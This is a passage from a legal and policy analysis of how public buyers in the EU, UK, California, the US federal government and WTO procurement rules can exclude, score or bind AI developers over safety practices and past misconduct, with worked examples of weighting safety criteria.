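Even if a ground applies, the company can avoid exclusion by proving that it is reliable again, a process known as self-cleaning. Under Article 57, it must have paid or undertaken to pay compensation for the damage, helped the investigating authorities establish the facts, and taken concrete technical, organisational and personnel measures to prevent a repeat. The buyer weighs these measures against the seriousness of the misconduct and must give reasons if it finds them insufficient. Companies excluded over unpaid tax or social security can't use self-cleaning and have to settle the debt instead. Companies that a court has excluded by final judgment can't use it either while the exclusion lasts, in the countries where the judgment has effect.

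An AI developer can meet some of these requirements by retraining a model, hiring more safety staff and paying an outside laboratory to check whether the fault has gone. Compensating victims is harder. If a chatbot made 3 million sexualised images, many of the people in them may never find out, so the developer could not pay them all. It could set up a claims fund, since the article accepts an undertaking to pay, but the buyer would need to check that the fund was big enough and that victims could use it.

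A supplier that wants to clear its record must also be open with the buyer. In *Vossloh Laeis*, a supplier that had taken part in a cartel refused to give the competition authority's decision to a Munich utility, one of the cartel's victims, because it thought cooperating with the authority was enough. The Court ruled that the utility could ask for the decision, although buyers may demand only what they strictly need for their assessment. This suggests that an AI developer that had told a regulator everything about an incident could not then withhold the regulator's report from a hospital considering its product.

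Buyers also have to be clear about what they expect. EU Law Live's *Court of Justice clarifies scope and effects of self-cleaning clause* covers *RTS infra* (2021), a Belgian case in which a buyer excluded two companies for misconduct on earlier contracts. The companies had not volunteered evidence of self-cleaning, meaning the corrective measures a supplier takes after misconduct. The Court held that a buyer can't hold this against them unless national rules or the tender documents required them to volunteer it. A tender for an AI system should therefore ask about past misconduct and corrective measures on the same form.

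### Germany's supply-chain law and the reform in Brussels

Member states can tie exclusion to other laws, as Germany has done for human rights. Its Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, in force since 2023, requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses in their own operations and among their suppliers. If a company receives a final fine above a threshold, normally €175,000 but higher for some breaches, public buyers should exclude it for up to three years or until it proves it has taken corrective measures ("self-cleaning"). Buyers can find these fines in a central register, and must hear the company before excluding it.

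This spares the buyer most of the investigation, which a specialist federal agency does instead. But the law would reach few AI developers, because it applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. That leaves out a foreign developer with only a sales office there. The law also deals mainly with a company's suppliers. The agency could fine a large developer for ignoring forced labour among the people who label its data, but probably not for what a police force did with its software.

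The exclusion rule depends on the fines, and the German government wants fewer of them. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish the companies' reporting duty and keep fines only for serious breaches. The coalition also plans to replace the Act with a law that implements the EU's due diligence directive, which EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to narrow. A buyer drafting conditions for a contract of several years can't be sure the present German thresholds will last.

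The European Commission's work programme for 2026 includes a revision of the procurement directives to simplify them and favour European products in strategic sectors. Any new law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, who usually get time to adapt, so buyers still have to apply Article 57 as it stands.

### Excluded and excludable suppliers in Britain

The United Kingdom replaced its version of the EU rules with the Procurement Act 2023, whose exclusion rules took effect on 24 February 2025. Scotland has its own rules. The Welsh Government's *Exclusions* (2026) explains how buyers should apply the Act.

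The Act distinguishes an excluded supplier, which the buyer must reject, from an excludable supplier, which it may reject. In either case, the buyer must decide whether a ground in the Act applies and whether the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to occur again. If they are neither, the buyer can't exclude the company, however serious the original offence. The mandatory grounds include convictions for corporate manslaughter, fraud, bribery, modern slavery and tax offences, as well as some grounds that don't require a conviction, such as taking part in a cartel. An equivalent foreign conviction also counts.

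The most important ground for AI developers is again professional misconduct, which makes a supplier excludable if it calls the supplier's integrity into question. Under Schedule 7 of the Act, professional misconduct includes dishonesty, impropriety and serious breaches of ethical or professional standards, "whether those standards are mandatory or not". The buyer can make its own finding of such misconduct or rely on a ruling by a court, regulator or other authority. Both the misconduct and the ruling can be from outside the United Kingdom.

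According to the Welsh Government, the standards that apply to a company can include data protection, voluntary industry codes that the company has signed, and even its own internal policies and statements of values. On this reading, a developer could be guilty of professional misconduct if it knowingly released a model in breach of its own published safety framework, or if it seriously broke the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The American and EU rules are less clearly open to such a reading.

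Excluding suppliers for breaking their safety commitments creates an awkward incentive, because a developer with an ambitious safety framework risks exclusion on this basis while one that has promised nothing does not. The requirement that a breach be serious helps a little, because an honest developer that misses a deadline and says so has not put its integrity in doubt. A buyer can help more by asking every bidder to state its safety commitments in the tender, so that this basis for exclusion can apply to all of them.

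The test of recurrence also supports considering a supplier's conduct elsewhere. The Welsh Government says buyers may want to focus on the lifetime of the contract, but the repeat could happen anywhere in the supplier's operations, not just in its work for the buyer. If xAI bid to supply a memo-drafting assistant, a British office could therefore ask whether Grok was likely to produce more sexualised images on X, even though the office would never use that feature.

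The buyer would then have to decide whether to use its discretion, and the connection with the contract matters more at this stage. The guidance suggests that a buyer of IT support might choose not to exclude a supplier for environmental misconduct overseas in another sector. The other factors it lists are the seriousness of the misconduct, the time since it happened, the availability of other suppliers and the effect on public services. The price of the bid is irrelevant to this decision, so a supplier can't avoid exclusion with a low offer like Grok's $0.42. The guidance also tells buyers not to adopt a policy of always, or never, excluding on a particular ground. A department that announced it would reject every developer with a data-protection fine would make the same mistake as the Polish legislators in *Forposta*.

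When assessing self-cleaning, a British buyer considers much the same things as an EU buyer: compensation, changes in staff or management, new procedures, the time that has passed and anything else it finds relevant. The Welsh Government tells buyers to give promises less weight than completed action and not to accept promises alone. Buyers can ask the supplier to pay for an independent audit where that is proportionate. For a developer, this could mean letting outside testers examine the corrected model.

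Official sources differ on how far back a buyer may look at professional misconduct. Under Schedule 7, as it appears on the official legislation website, decision-makers must ignore misconduct that they knew or should have known about more than three years before their decision. The Welsh Government describes a general limit of five years and treats the three-year limit as a transitional rule for events before the Act took effect. Until a court or an amendment resolves this, a cautious buyer would avoid relying on misconduct that has been public for more than three years.

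### Related companies and resellers

Misconduct by a connected person can count against a supplier. Connected persons include directors, parent companies, subsidiaries and others with significant influence over the supplier or under its influence. Two companies with the same parent are normally not connected persons. X's misconduct could therefore count against xAI if xAI owned X, but generally not if both merely had the same parent. A buyer has to establish the corporate structure at the time of the tender, and an AI company's structure can change within a year. The misconduct must still call the supplier's own integrity into question, and the guidance lets buyers be more lenient where the connection is weak.

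Under the British rules, a predecessor company counts as connected to a supplier only if it became insolvent, stopped trading and in effect passed its business to that supplier. Norway's Council on Ethics counted Verint's surveillance sales against Cognyte because Cognyte had taken over the staff and customers. A British buyer couldn't use the predecessor rule to do the same, because Verint went on trading after the split. It might use another category, for persons in an equivalent position to those on the list, but it would have to argue that Verint belongs in it.

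Different rules apply to Bidder C, the integrator that offers A's model. If C relies on A to meet the conditions for taking part, such as proof of technical ability, then A is an "associated person" and A's misconduct can make C excludable. If C names A only as a subcontractor, the agency must check whether A is on the debarment list and may ask for more information. In both cases the agency must let C replace A before excluding C. Replacing A is feasible for an AI assistant if C's software can run on another developer's model, though the agency would have to make sure that the change didn't give C an unfair second chance to improve its bid.

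A developer may also be neither. The Welsh Government says that a company isn't a subcontractor just because it has a commercial relationship with the supplier, such as an existing supply contract. If C already holds a general licence for A's model and uses it for all its customers, C could argue that it is not subcontracting anything to A. The agency can avoid this argument by requiring bidders to name the developer of any model they use and to rely on that developer's evidence for the technical conditions.

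### Risk rather than punishment

The Welsh Government calls exclusion "a purely risk-based approach" and says it is not a punishment or a way to deter other suppliers. This explains the recurrence test and the time limits, and it means British exclusion is closest to the protection reason.

The guidance, however, covers more risks than the health agency's worry about its own contract. It includes risks to the reliable delivery of contracts, fair competition and public money, but also to public confidence in suppliers' honesty, the public, the environment, national security and employees' rights. A developer whose consumer app endangers children could be a risk to the public without being a risk to the hospital that buys its transcription software. Concern for public confidence is also close to the wish not to be seen dealing with wrongdoers. A buyer that wants to avoid complicity could often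 describe its worry as one of these risks, provided the wrongdoing is likely to continue.

Influencing suppliers' behaviour is a lesser aim of exclusion. The Welsh Government's guidance on debarment repeats that debarment isn't a punishment, but says that it aims to "incentivise suppliers to achieve excellent corporate compliance". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that exclusion isn't meant to deter. Most likely, the government welcomes the incentive but doesn't want buyers to exclude anyone to create it. A minister who debarred one developer mainly to deter others would risk an appeal.

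### The debarment list

In the UK, only a government minister can put a company on the debarment list, which every buyer must check. If the company is listed on a mandatory ground, buyers must reject it, with narrow exceptions such as urgent contracts that nobody else can fulfil. If the ground is discretionary, a buyer may still choose the company but should have good reasons.

The Debarment Review Service (DRS), which joined the Government Commercial Agency in April 2026, investigates suppliers on every ground except national security. Anyone can refer a supplier to it, and buyers must report the suppliers they exclude. Its *Debarment Protocol* (2026) sets out how it decides whether it can investigate a case, whether it should, and when. A case normally has to rate as high risk on at least one published criterion to go ahead. Reasons for not investigating include court cases that an investigation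 could prejudice, another authority being better placed to act, and a time limit with six months or less left.

If the service finds the supplier excluded or excludable, it considers how debarment would affect existing contracts, the market, the cost of finding another supplier, investment in the UK and essential services. It also considers the reaction of the public, the media and members of parliament, and any diplomatic consequences. These are proper questions for a minister, but they make debarment least likely for the suppliers that government depends on most, a protection that a small developer with few public contracts does not have. Norway had the same difficulty with its largest holdings.

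A company gets notice of the investigation and can reply. If the minister decides to list it, the company has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision and 30 days to appeal. The court can overturn the decision only for a material mistake of law. A listing usually lasts up to five years from the event, or from when the government should have known of it. The minister must remove the company earlier if it is no longer excluded or excludable.

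National security cases go through a separate unit. According to the Cabinet Office's *The National Security Unit for Procurement* (2025), most buyers need a minister's agreement before excluding a supplier on this ground, although government departments only have to consult the unit. A minister can also debar a company from certain kinds of contract, such as technology for sensitive government sites. The government could therefore keep a developer's model out of a military network while a library went on using it.

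### What became of the Grenfell investigations

The first prominent test of debarment concerned Grenfell Tower, a west London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. After a public inquiry published its final report, the government told the UK Parliament in February 2025 that it would investigate seven organisations for professional misconduct. The Independent lists them as the cladding firm Arconic, the insulation firm Kingspan, Saint-Gobain, Exova, Rydon, Studio E and Harley Facades. Saint-Gobain is on the list because it used to own the insulation maker Celotex.

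The investigations lasted only a few months. On 10 July, the minister announced that they would be paused until the criminal investigation and any trials were over (McFadden, 2025, *Procurement Act 2023 investigations*). Police and prosecutors had warned that the debarment cases could prejudice those proceedings. The minister stressed that the service had reached no conclusion and that buyers could still make their own decisions about the seven companies.

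The pause could be long. Scottish Construction Now's *Police submit Grenfell investigation file to Crown Prosecution Service* reports that the police have asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 companies. Lawyers expect these cases to be difficult because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex, according to Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*. Meanwhile, the time limit for professional misconduct keeps running. The inquiry reported in September 2024, so the government could lose the use of its findings by September 2029, or by September 2027 if the three-year limit applies. A conviction would count as a new event, and one for corporate manslaughter would be a mandatory ground for exclusion. This may be what McFadden meant when he said that convictions could allow stronger action.

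No other case has put a supplier on the list. The Ministry of Defence (2026) confirmed on 3 August 2026, almost 18 months after the powers took effect, that the list was empty. The ministry was answering a question prompted by a senior official's reported statement to a parliamentary committee that the Act let the ministry debar fraudulent suppliers. It explained that it can only refer them. The published *Debarment List* has eight column headings and no entries.

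British buyers can exclude suppliers that aren't on the list, so an empty list doesn't mean that they never exclude anyone. But a buyer with doubts about an AI developer can't expect central government to have resolved them. The Grenfell cases suggest that central government is least likely to decide in time after the worst harms, because those lead to police investigations. After an AI disaster, a developer, an integrator and a public body could each blame the others, and prosecutors might take as long as they have over Grenfell to work out who was responsible. Meanwhile, the health agency would have to make its own decision on whatever evidence it could lawfully use.

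The two systems compare as follows.

| Measure | Main grounds | Who decides | Longest period | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU mandatory exclusion | Final conviction for listed crimes; a final ruling on unpaid tax | The buyer, with no choice unless national law allows an exception | Five years from the conviction, unless the court set another period; for tax, until the company pays | Self-cleaning for convictions, unless a court imposed the exclusion; payment for tax |
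| EU discretionary exclusion | Grave professional misconduct, labour and social breaches, collusion, failure on public contracts, misleading the buyer | The buyer, case by case; national law may require exclusion | Three years from the relevant event | Self-cleaning: compensation, cooperation and concrete measures |
| UK mandatory exclusion | Listed convictions, cartels and some tax misconduct | The buyer | Events from the past five years | Evidence that the circumstances have ended and are unlikely to recur |
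| UK discretionary exclusion | Professional misconduct, labour and environmental misconduct, poor performance, national security | The buyer; most need a minister's agreement on national security | Five years from awareness under the guidance; three for professional misconduct on the Act's published wording | The same evidence, or the buyer's discretion |
| UK debarment | Any mandatory or discretionary ground | A minister, after an investigation | Usually up to five years from the event or from awareness of it | Application for removal after a material change or significant new information; appeal on a mistake of law |

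## Using conditions milder than exclusion

If the health agency has no grounds to exclude bidder B, or thinks exclusion would go too far, it can still take safety practices into account. It can ask every bidder for an attestation, a signed statement about the bidder's policies and safeguards. It can also score bids partly on safety, or put safety duties in the contract, with rights to check compliance and to terminate it.

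Attestations, scored criteria and contract clauses differ mainly in what happens to a developer that falls short. A bidder that refuses to sign an attestation is excluded, but one that signs may face no follow-up. A bidder with poor safety evidence loses points but can still win on price. A contractor that breaks a clause already has the contract, so the agency has to discover the breach and be willing to act on it while its staff depend on the system.

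### California's attestations

On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave the state's Department of General Services and Department of Technology until 28 July to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Companies would have to attest to and explain their policies and safeguards, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The certifications would cover illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent; models that display harmful bias; and violations of civil rights.

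The order builds on one Newsom issued in September 2023, as Alston & Bird notes. It applies to vendors anywhere in the United States, but it does not reopen existing contracts or have the force of law, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

Because companies would attest to their policies as well as to one product's performance, the questions could extend well beyond the contract. If xAI offered California a tool for drafting memos, the state could ask about the images that Grok made on X. But xAI could truthfully describe a policy against such images even if users were still making them. The answers would be more useful if the form asked for checkable facts, such as how many reports of illegal images a company received last year and how quickly it removed them. The state could also hold a company to a signed answer, since knowingly lying on a government form is riskier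 than publishing a misleading blog post.

One 2026 news headline, *California to bar AI vendors that can't prove bias safeguards*, overstated the order. A company can attest to a safeguard without proving that it works, and the order says only that the certifications "may" enter the state's contracting processes, so whether a bidder has to sign one depends on what the departments adopt and which tenders use it. Ropes & Gray calls the order legally modest. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, argues that vendors can't afford to leave the Californian market, so the state can set standards without legislation. California can change its own bidding forms without a statute, but officials who present the forms as rules for the whole industry would invite a challenge like the one in *Gould*.

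The order also covers companies that the federal government has shut out. It directs state agencies to review federal procurement designations and reform California's rules on contractor responsibility, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026). Bloomberg Government reports that the state's chief information security officer may depart from federal supply-chain risk designations, such as the Pentagon's designation of the AI developer Anthropic. California can thus reach its own view of a company, much as European Union law expects a buyer to do when another authority has made a finding.

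### The link to the subject matter

A European buyer couldn't simply copy California's form. Under Directive 2014/24, the conditions for taking part in a tender may concern only a bidder's right to practise its trade, its finances and its technical and professional ability. A general promise to behave responsibly fits none of these. Award criteria and contract conditions can cover more, but they must be linked to what the buyer is buying.

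The leading case is *Commission v Netherlands* (C-368/10), which the European Commission brought and the Court of Justice decided in 2012. In 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland had invited bids to supply and manage coffee machines. It wanted coffee and tea with the Max Havelaar label for fair trade and the EKO label for organic farming, and it gave points if other ingredients carried the labels. It also expected bidders to practise sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business.

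The Court accepted that a buyer may give points for fair trade, even though fair trade sugar is physically the same as any other sugar, because an award criterion can concern how goods were traded. The province still lost because it had tied the points to particular labels instead of publishing the standards behind them and accepting other proof. Its demand for socially responsible business also failed, because it was not among the abilities a buyer could require and was too vague for bidders to know what they had to show.

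The 2014 directive adopted the Court's approach. An award criterion has the necessary link if it relates to the works, goods or services being bought "in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle", including how the supplier produces or trades them. But the directive's recitals rule out criteria about general corporate policy and say buyers should not be allowed to require bidders to have a particular social or environmental responsibility policy. The United Kingdom's Procurement Act also requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract.

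An older Austrian case, *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), shows how an award criterion based on conduct elsewhere can lose its link to the contract. The Austrian government was buying electricity and gave points for renewable power, but it counted only the renewable electricity a bidder could supply beyond what the government expected to use. The Court of Justice objected that this rewarded bidders for electricity they sold to other customers. An AI buyer would make the same mistake if it gave bidders points for testing models it would never use.

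### Drafting a safety criterion that qualifies

This problem is easier with AI than with electricity because a developer's customers share the same model, so tests the developer ran for all of them also cover the model the health agency would get. The agency can score those tests if it asks about the model rather than the company. The following wordings show the difference.

| What the agency cares about | Wording likely to fail | Wording more likely to qualify |
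|---|---|---|
| Testing | The bidder has a published AI safety framework | The bidder supplies test results for the model version it will deliver, with the methods, the faults found and the fixes |
| Incidents | The bidder has had no serious incidents | The bidder lists serious faults that it knows of in the delivered model, whichever customer found them, and shows what it did about them |
| Safety staff | The bidder employs at least 50 safety researchers | The bidder names the staff who will monitor the delivered system and describes their experience |
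| Data workers | The bidder treats workers fairly in all its operations | The bidder shows what it paid the people who labelled data for the delivered model |
| Surveillance sales | The bidder does not sell to abusive police forces | None, unless the sale involves the product being bought |

The row on data workers is the closest to the coffee case. Their pay has no effect on how well the assistant summarises patient notes, but their work is part of how the developer made the model, just as the farmer's terms of trade are part of how fair trade sugar is supplied. The last row shows the limit of these conditions. An agency that objects to a developer's surveillance sales because it doesn't want to be complicit has to rely on an exclusion ground, such as grave professional misconduct, and meet the higher standard of proof.

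Some tests are harder to classify. Many developers check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, though a hospital clerk is unlikely to ask for such help. These tests are arguably a stage in producing the delivered model, which would link them to the contract. But the criterion must also be proportionate, and an agency buying for a hospital could more easily defend awarding points for tests on patient privacy and dangerous medical advice. A buyer of software for a biology laboratory could give the weapons tests far more weight.

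The agency also has to accept other proof, as North Holland should have done. If it gives points only for a particular certificate, or only for published results, it may shut out a company that has done equally good work. B has published nothing, but it may have test results it could give the agency in confidence.

A developer may replace the model several times during a four-year contract, so test results from the bidding stage soon go out of date. The agency can make the same tests a contract condition for every later version. It should do so in the original tender, because European rules limit how much a buyer can change a contract after signing it.

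### How many points safety should get

Suppose the agency scores quality, price and safety. A's bid earns 80% of the quality points, 80% of the price points and 90% of the safety points. B's assistant is slightly better and cheaper, but B supplies little evidence of testing, so its bid earns 86%, 90% and 30%. Which bid wins depends on how much weight the agency gives each criterion.

| Weights and bidder | Quality | Price | Safety | Total |
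|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/40/10, bidder A | 40 | 32 | 9 | 81 |
| 50/40/10, bidder B | 43 | 36 | 3 | 82 |
| 45/35/20, bidder A | 36 | 28 | 18 | 82 |
| 45/35/20, bidder B | 38.7 | 31.5 | 6 | 76.2 |

B wins by one point if safety is worth 10 points, but A wins by 5.8 if it is worth 20. If the agency keeps quality and price in the ratio of five to four, A overtakes B once safety is worth about 11.5 points. An official who knew the bids could therefore pick the winner with a change too small for most people to notice, so the agency has to publish its weights before bids arrive. It can first test them on a few invented bids to see whether it would be content with the results.

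An agency can work out how much money a weight represents, though officials often choose weights because they look reasonable. Suppose B's bid is 2 million euros cheaper than A's, and the tender's formula converts that difference into a tenth of the price points. Under the first set of weights, a tenth of the price points is 4 points, so each point is worth 500,000 euros and the agency is valuing A's 6-point lead on safety at 3 million euros. Under the second set, 2 million euros corresponds to 3.5 points, so A's 12-point lead is worth almost 6.9 million euros.

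The agency can then ask whether better safety practices are worth that much. Suppose it fears a data breach costing 50 million euros. A weight of 10 makes sense if A's practices lower the chance of a breach by 6 percentage points, and a weight of 20 if they lower it by nearly 14. If the agency thinks B has only an 8 per cent chance of a breach, breaches alone can't justify the larger weight, even if A were perfectly safe. That weight might still be right if the agency also counts harm to patients from bad advice or the cost of switching off a faulty system. These estimates will be rough, but they are a better basis for choosing a weight than copying another agency's.

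An agency that wants to influence developers may prefer a larger weight than its own risks justify. If protection justifies 10 points and the agency chooses 20, the extra 10 points raise the value it places on A's lead by about 3.9 million euros. That is roughly how much extra it is prepared to pay for influence, and it should say so when it approves the tender.

European law allows award criteria to carry large weights. In *EVN and Wienstrom*, the Court of Justice had no objection to giving renewable power 45 per cent of the score, although it rejected the criterion on other grounds and said that a buyer must be able to verify what bidders claim. In *Montte* (2018), it also accepted minimum scores. If the agency required at least 0.40 on safety, B would be eliminated whatever its price. That comes close to exclusion, but the decision would rest on B's bid rather than its past conduct, and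 B could score better in the next tender by supplying evidence.

### The General Services Administration's clause

Points reward what a bidder shows before it wins, so a buyer needs contract terms to control what the developer does afterwards. The US General Services Administration worked on such terms for much of 2026, and its drafts show that a government can use a contract to weaken a developer's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

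The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the developer to retrain the model. A developer whose policy prohibited mass surveillance, for example, could not have enforced it against an agency whose surveillance was lawful. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes vendor safety policies as "overridden". The clause would also have taken precedence over the developer's commercial terms.

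The agency published a second draft on 17 June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the new licence covered only the contract's purposes and scope of work, and only the model's commercially available features. The draft also replaced a rule that contractors could use only American AI systems with a ban on models controlled by foreign governments. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government would have to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still found parts of the draft unworkable (PSC, 2026).

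The agency received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the clause around 1 October as a class deviation, which is also how agencies adopted the new Part 9. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, so the wording may change again. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and office software with a language model as a material feature, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally.

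The largest change concerned political neutrality. A presidential order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that a model must not favour. The final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responds "Hallelujah" to the change in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause no longer lists the principles, but a contractor must still document its tests against them on request. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds hard to interpret. A buyer in the EU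 would have trouble using such a term, because bidders there must be able to tell what the buyer wants.

The March draft's provisions on testing and replacement are the most useful ones for a buyer that wants safety terms. They let the government test the system as set up for government users, at any time and with its own benchmarks, and keep those benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare the model for the test. The draft also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days to try a major new version before it replaced the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. The health agency could use that time to repeat the tests it scored at the bidding stage. To inspect the developer's consumer app, the agency would need a separate right to see records or send independent auditors, and it should limit that right to faults in the shared model.

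The rights to suspend and leave are less well balanced. Earlier drafts let the government suspend a model until the contractor had fixed its performance problems. The final clause dropped that limit, as Will reports. This helps an agency that finds a dangerous fault and can't wait for proof, but no wording entitles a developer to return once it has fixed the fault. An agency whose aim is protection could keep the immediate right to suspend and commit to lifting the suspension once the model passes specified tests.

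When the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is now capped at 25 per cent of the order's value. If the health agency had a 10-million-euro order and spent 4 million on removing the assistant, it could recover at most 2.5 million. It would have to pay at least 1.5 million itself because of the developer's breach, which makes it less likely to use its right to end the order.

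### Reaching the developer behind bidder C

If the health agency chooses C, A will not have signed any of these terms, even though the model is A's. The General Services Administration tried several ways to close this gap.

The March version of GSA's proposed clause made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", including a company that only indirectly supplied or licensed the AI. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the contractor would also have had to obtain the government's licence from AI vendors at every level of the supply chain. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for the developer of its underlying model, even though it used that model under online terms it could not negotiate.

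The June draft divided the work among developers, operators, integrators and service providers and passed duties down to each. These duties could reach companies that had no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The Professional Services Council objected on behalf of developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so a developer may not know that a particular contractor exists.

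The final version's test is narrower, covering only subcontractors that handle government data. But these still include any supplier or vendor that handles such data in connection with the contract, even one that deals only with another subcontractor, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The main contractor shows compliance by passing the terms down, collecting attestations from subcontractors and documenting its checks. It must report a material violation within 72 hours.

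If C were selling to an American agency under this clause, the way C ran A's model would determine which companies had duties. If C sent each question to A's servers, A would handle government data, and C would have to get A to accept the terms or find another model. If C ran the model through a cloud company, the cloud company would probably be a subcontractor, but A might not be. If C ran the model on its own servers, A would have no duties to the agency. One advantage of this set-up is that A couldn't change the model unless C installed a new version. But if A learned from another customer that the model could leak private records, C and the agency might not hear about it.

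The health agency could cover all three arrangements by asking C to submit a signed undertaking from A with its bid. In it, A would confirm which model version C is offering, supply the test results, and promise to tell both C and the agency about serious faults it finds in that version through any customer. The construction industry uses a similar document, the collateral warranty, in which a subcontractor makes promises directly to the building's owner. The agency could enforce the undertaking against A itself, instead of relying on C to sue its own main supplier.

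But A is also bidding, so it could refuse to sign and so remove a competitor, or ask C for a higher price in return. The agency can reduce this risk by requiring any developer that bids to offer the same undertaking to companies that resell its model for the same tender. It would need to check that competition law and its own procurement rules allow this. It could also let C supply its own tests of the model if A won't share results.

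The scoring should separate the model from the service around it. Of 20 safety points, for example, the agency could give 12 for tests of the model and 8 for how the bidder will run and monitor the assistant. C could then earn the same marks as A for the model if it supplied equally good evidence, but the other 8 would depend on C's own plans for running and monitoring the assistant. If C has only its own laboratory tests, it should get fewer than the full 12, because those tests don't include what A has learned from everyone else who uses the model.

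## Checking the condition against trade agreements

The health agency's safety criterion could comply with domestic procurement law and still breach a trade agreement. The most important such agreement is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), whose members open many of their public contracts to one another's companies. A foreign developer that loses a contract over its conduct elsewhere can ask its government to complain that the condition breached the GPA.

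### Which buyers and purchases the GPA covers

The GPA binds only the WTO members that have joined it. At the end of 2025 it had 22 parties, counting the European Union and its 27 member states as one, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway. China and Russia have been negotiating to join, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement*. China removed one obstacle in September 2025, when it announced that it would no longer seek new special treatment as a developing country, as the procurement specialist Jean Heilman Grier explains in Djaghe's *WTO Procurement Agreement*.

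Each party to the GPA lists the public bodies, goods and services it is opening to foreign companies and sets a minimum contract value. In 2026 and 2027, the American minimum for goods and services is $174,000 for federal purchases and $474,000 for state purchases, according to PolicyRisk. The United States listed 37 states, including California, so California's planned attestations would have to comply with the agreement when a contract is large enough. The GPA doesn't cover grants, so a government is freer to attach conditions to research money for developers.

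The GPA, reprinted in English in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad) as *Overeenkomst inzake overheidsopdrachten*, requires buyers to count the value of the whole contract, including any options. The health agency's contract is worth 40 million euros over four years, far above any threshold. At $0.42 per agency for Grok, a thousand federal agencies would pay xAI $420 in total, so the offer looks too small for the GPA to apply. But the agreement bars buyers from choosing a valuation method to avoid its rules, and a token price that leads to a paid renewal could lead to an accusation of doing so.

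Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, but the GPA requires each party to let suppliers challenge a purchase before a domestic court or review body.

### Equal treatment

Under Article IV, a party must treat suppliers, goods and services from other parties no less favourably than its own. It may not treat a locally established company worse because it has foreign owners or offers another party's goods or services. If the health agency is European and A is American, the agency can't mark C down because its assistant is built on an American model. The General Services Administration's March draft would have allowed contractors to use only American AI systems, which would have been hard to reconcile with this article.

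A condition can also conflict with a trade agreement without mentioning nationality. Under other WTO agreements with similar wording, panels have looked at a rule's effects as well as its text. If the agency accepted safety tests only from its national AI institute, and the institute had a long waiting list for foreign companies, a foreign developer could reasonably complain.

Article IV also bans offsets, which are conditions that encourage local development, such as requirements to invest in the buyer's country or license technology there. Requiring a developer with a poor safety record to fund a testing laboratory at a local university would probably be an offset, even if the laboratory did a lot of good. The agency can require the testing but cannot specify where it takes place.

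### Who may bid

Article VIII limits conditions for taking part to those "essential" to ensure that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity to do the work. A rule barring developers from bidding unless they have a safety framework for every model would probably fail this test, because a developer may be capable of delivering a medical assistant without having a framework for its image generator.

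The agency must, however, judge a supplier's abilities on its business both inside and outside the agency's country. If A's assistant has worked well or failed in Canadian hospitals, the agency must consider that. It also can't require bidders to have held a contract with a public body in a particular country. A developer new to government work may have only its private business as a record.

The same article lets a buyer exclude a supplier "where there is supporting evidence" on grounds such as false declarations, serious failures under earlier contracts and final judgments for serious crimes. The most useful ground for excluding a supplier over its conduct elsewhere is professional misconduct or other behaviour that casts doubt on its commercial integrity. The behaviour doesn't have to be especially grave, lead to a conviction or occur under a public contract. Because "such as" introduces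 the list, similar grounds are also possible.

European law is stricter on both points, since its list is closed and professional misconduct must be grave. An EU buyer that properly applies Article 57 of the directive is unlikely to breach this part of the GPA. A buyer in a country with looser rules has more reason to check its condition. Either buyer must promptly tell a rejected supplier of the decision and explain its reasons if asked.

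The scope of the commercial integrity ground is uncertain. WTO panels have issued only one report under the GPA, in 2000, and that complaint failed because the GPA didn't cover the Korean airport authority that ran the purchase. A developer that hid a security fault from its customers clearly falls within the ground's wording. One that openly sold a lawful surveillance tool to a repressive government is harder to classify, because its honesty as a trading partner may not be in doubt. Excluding a developer for such a sale would be easier to defend if it had also broken its own published rules or misled someone about the tool's use.

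### Specifications and scoring

An agency has more freedom when describing and scoring what it wants to buy. The GPA defines a technical specification to include "the processes and methods" of producing goods or providing services, so the agency can specify how the developer should have tested the model it delivers, as well as how well the assistant should perform.

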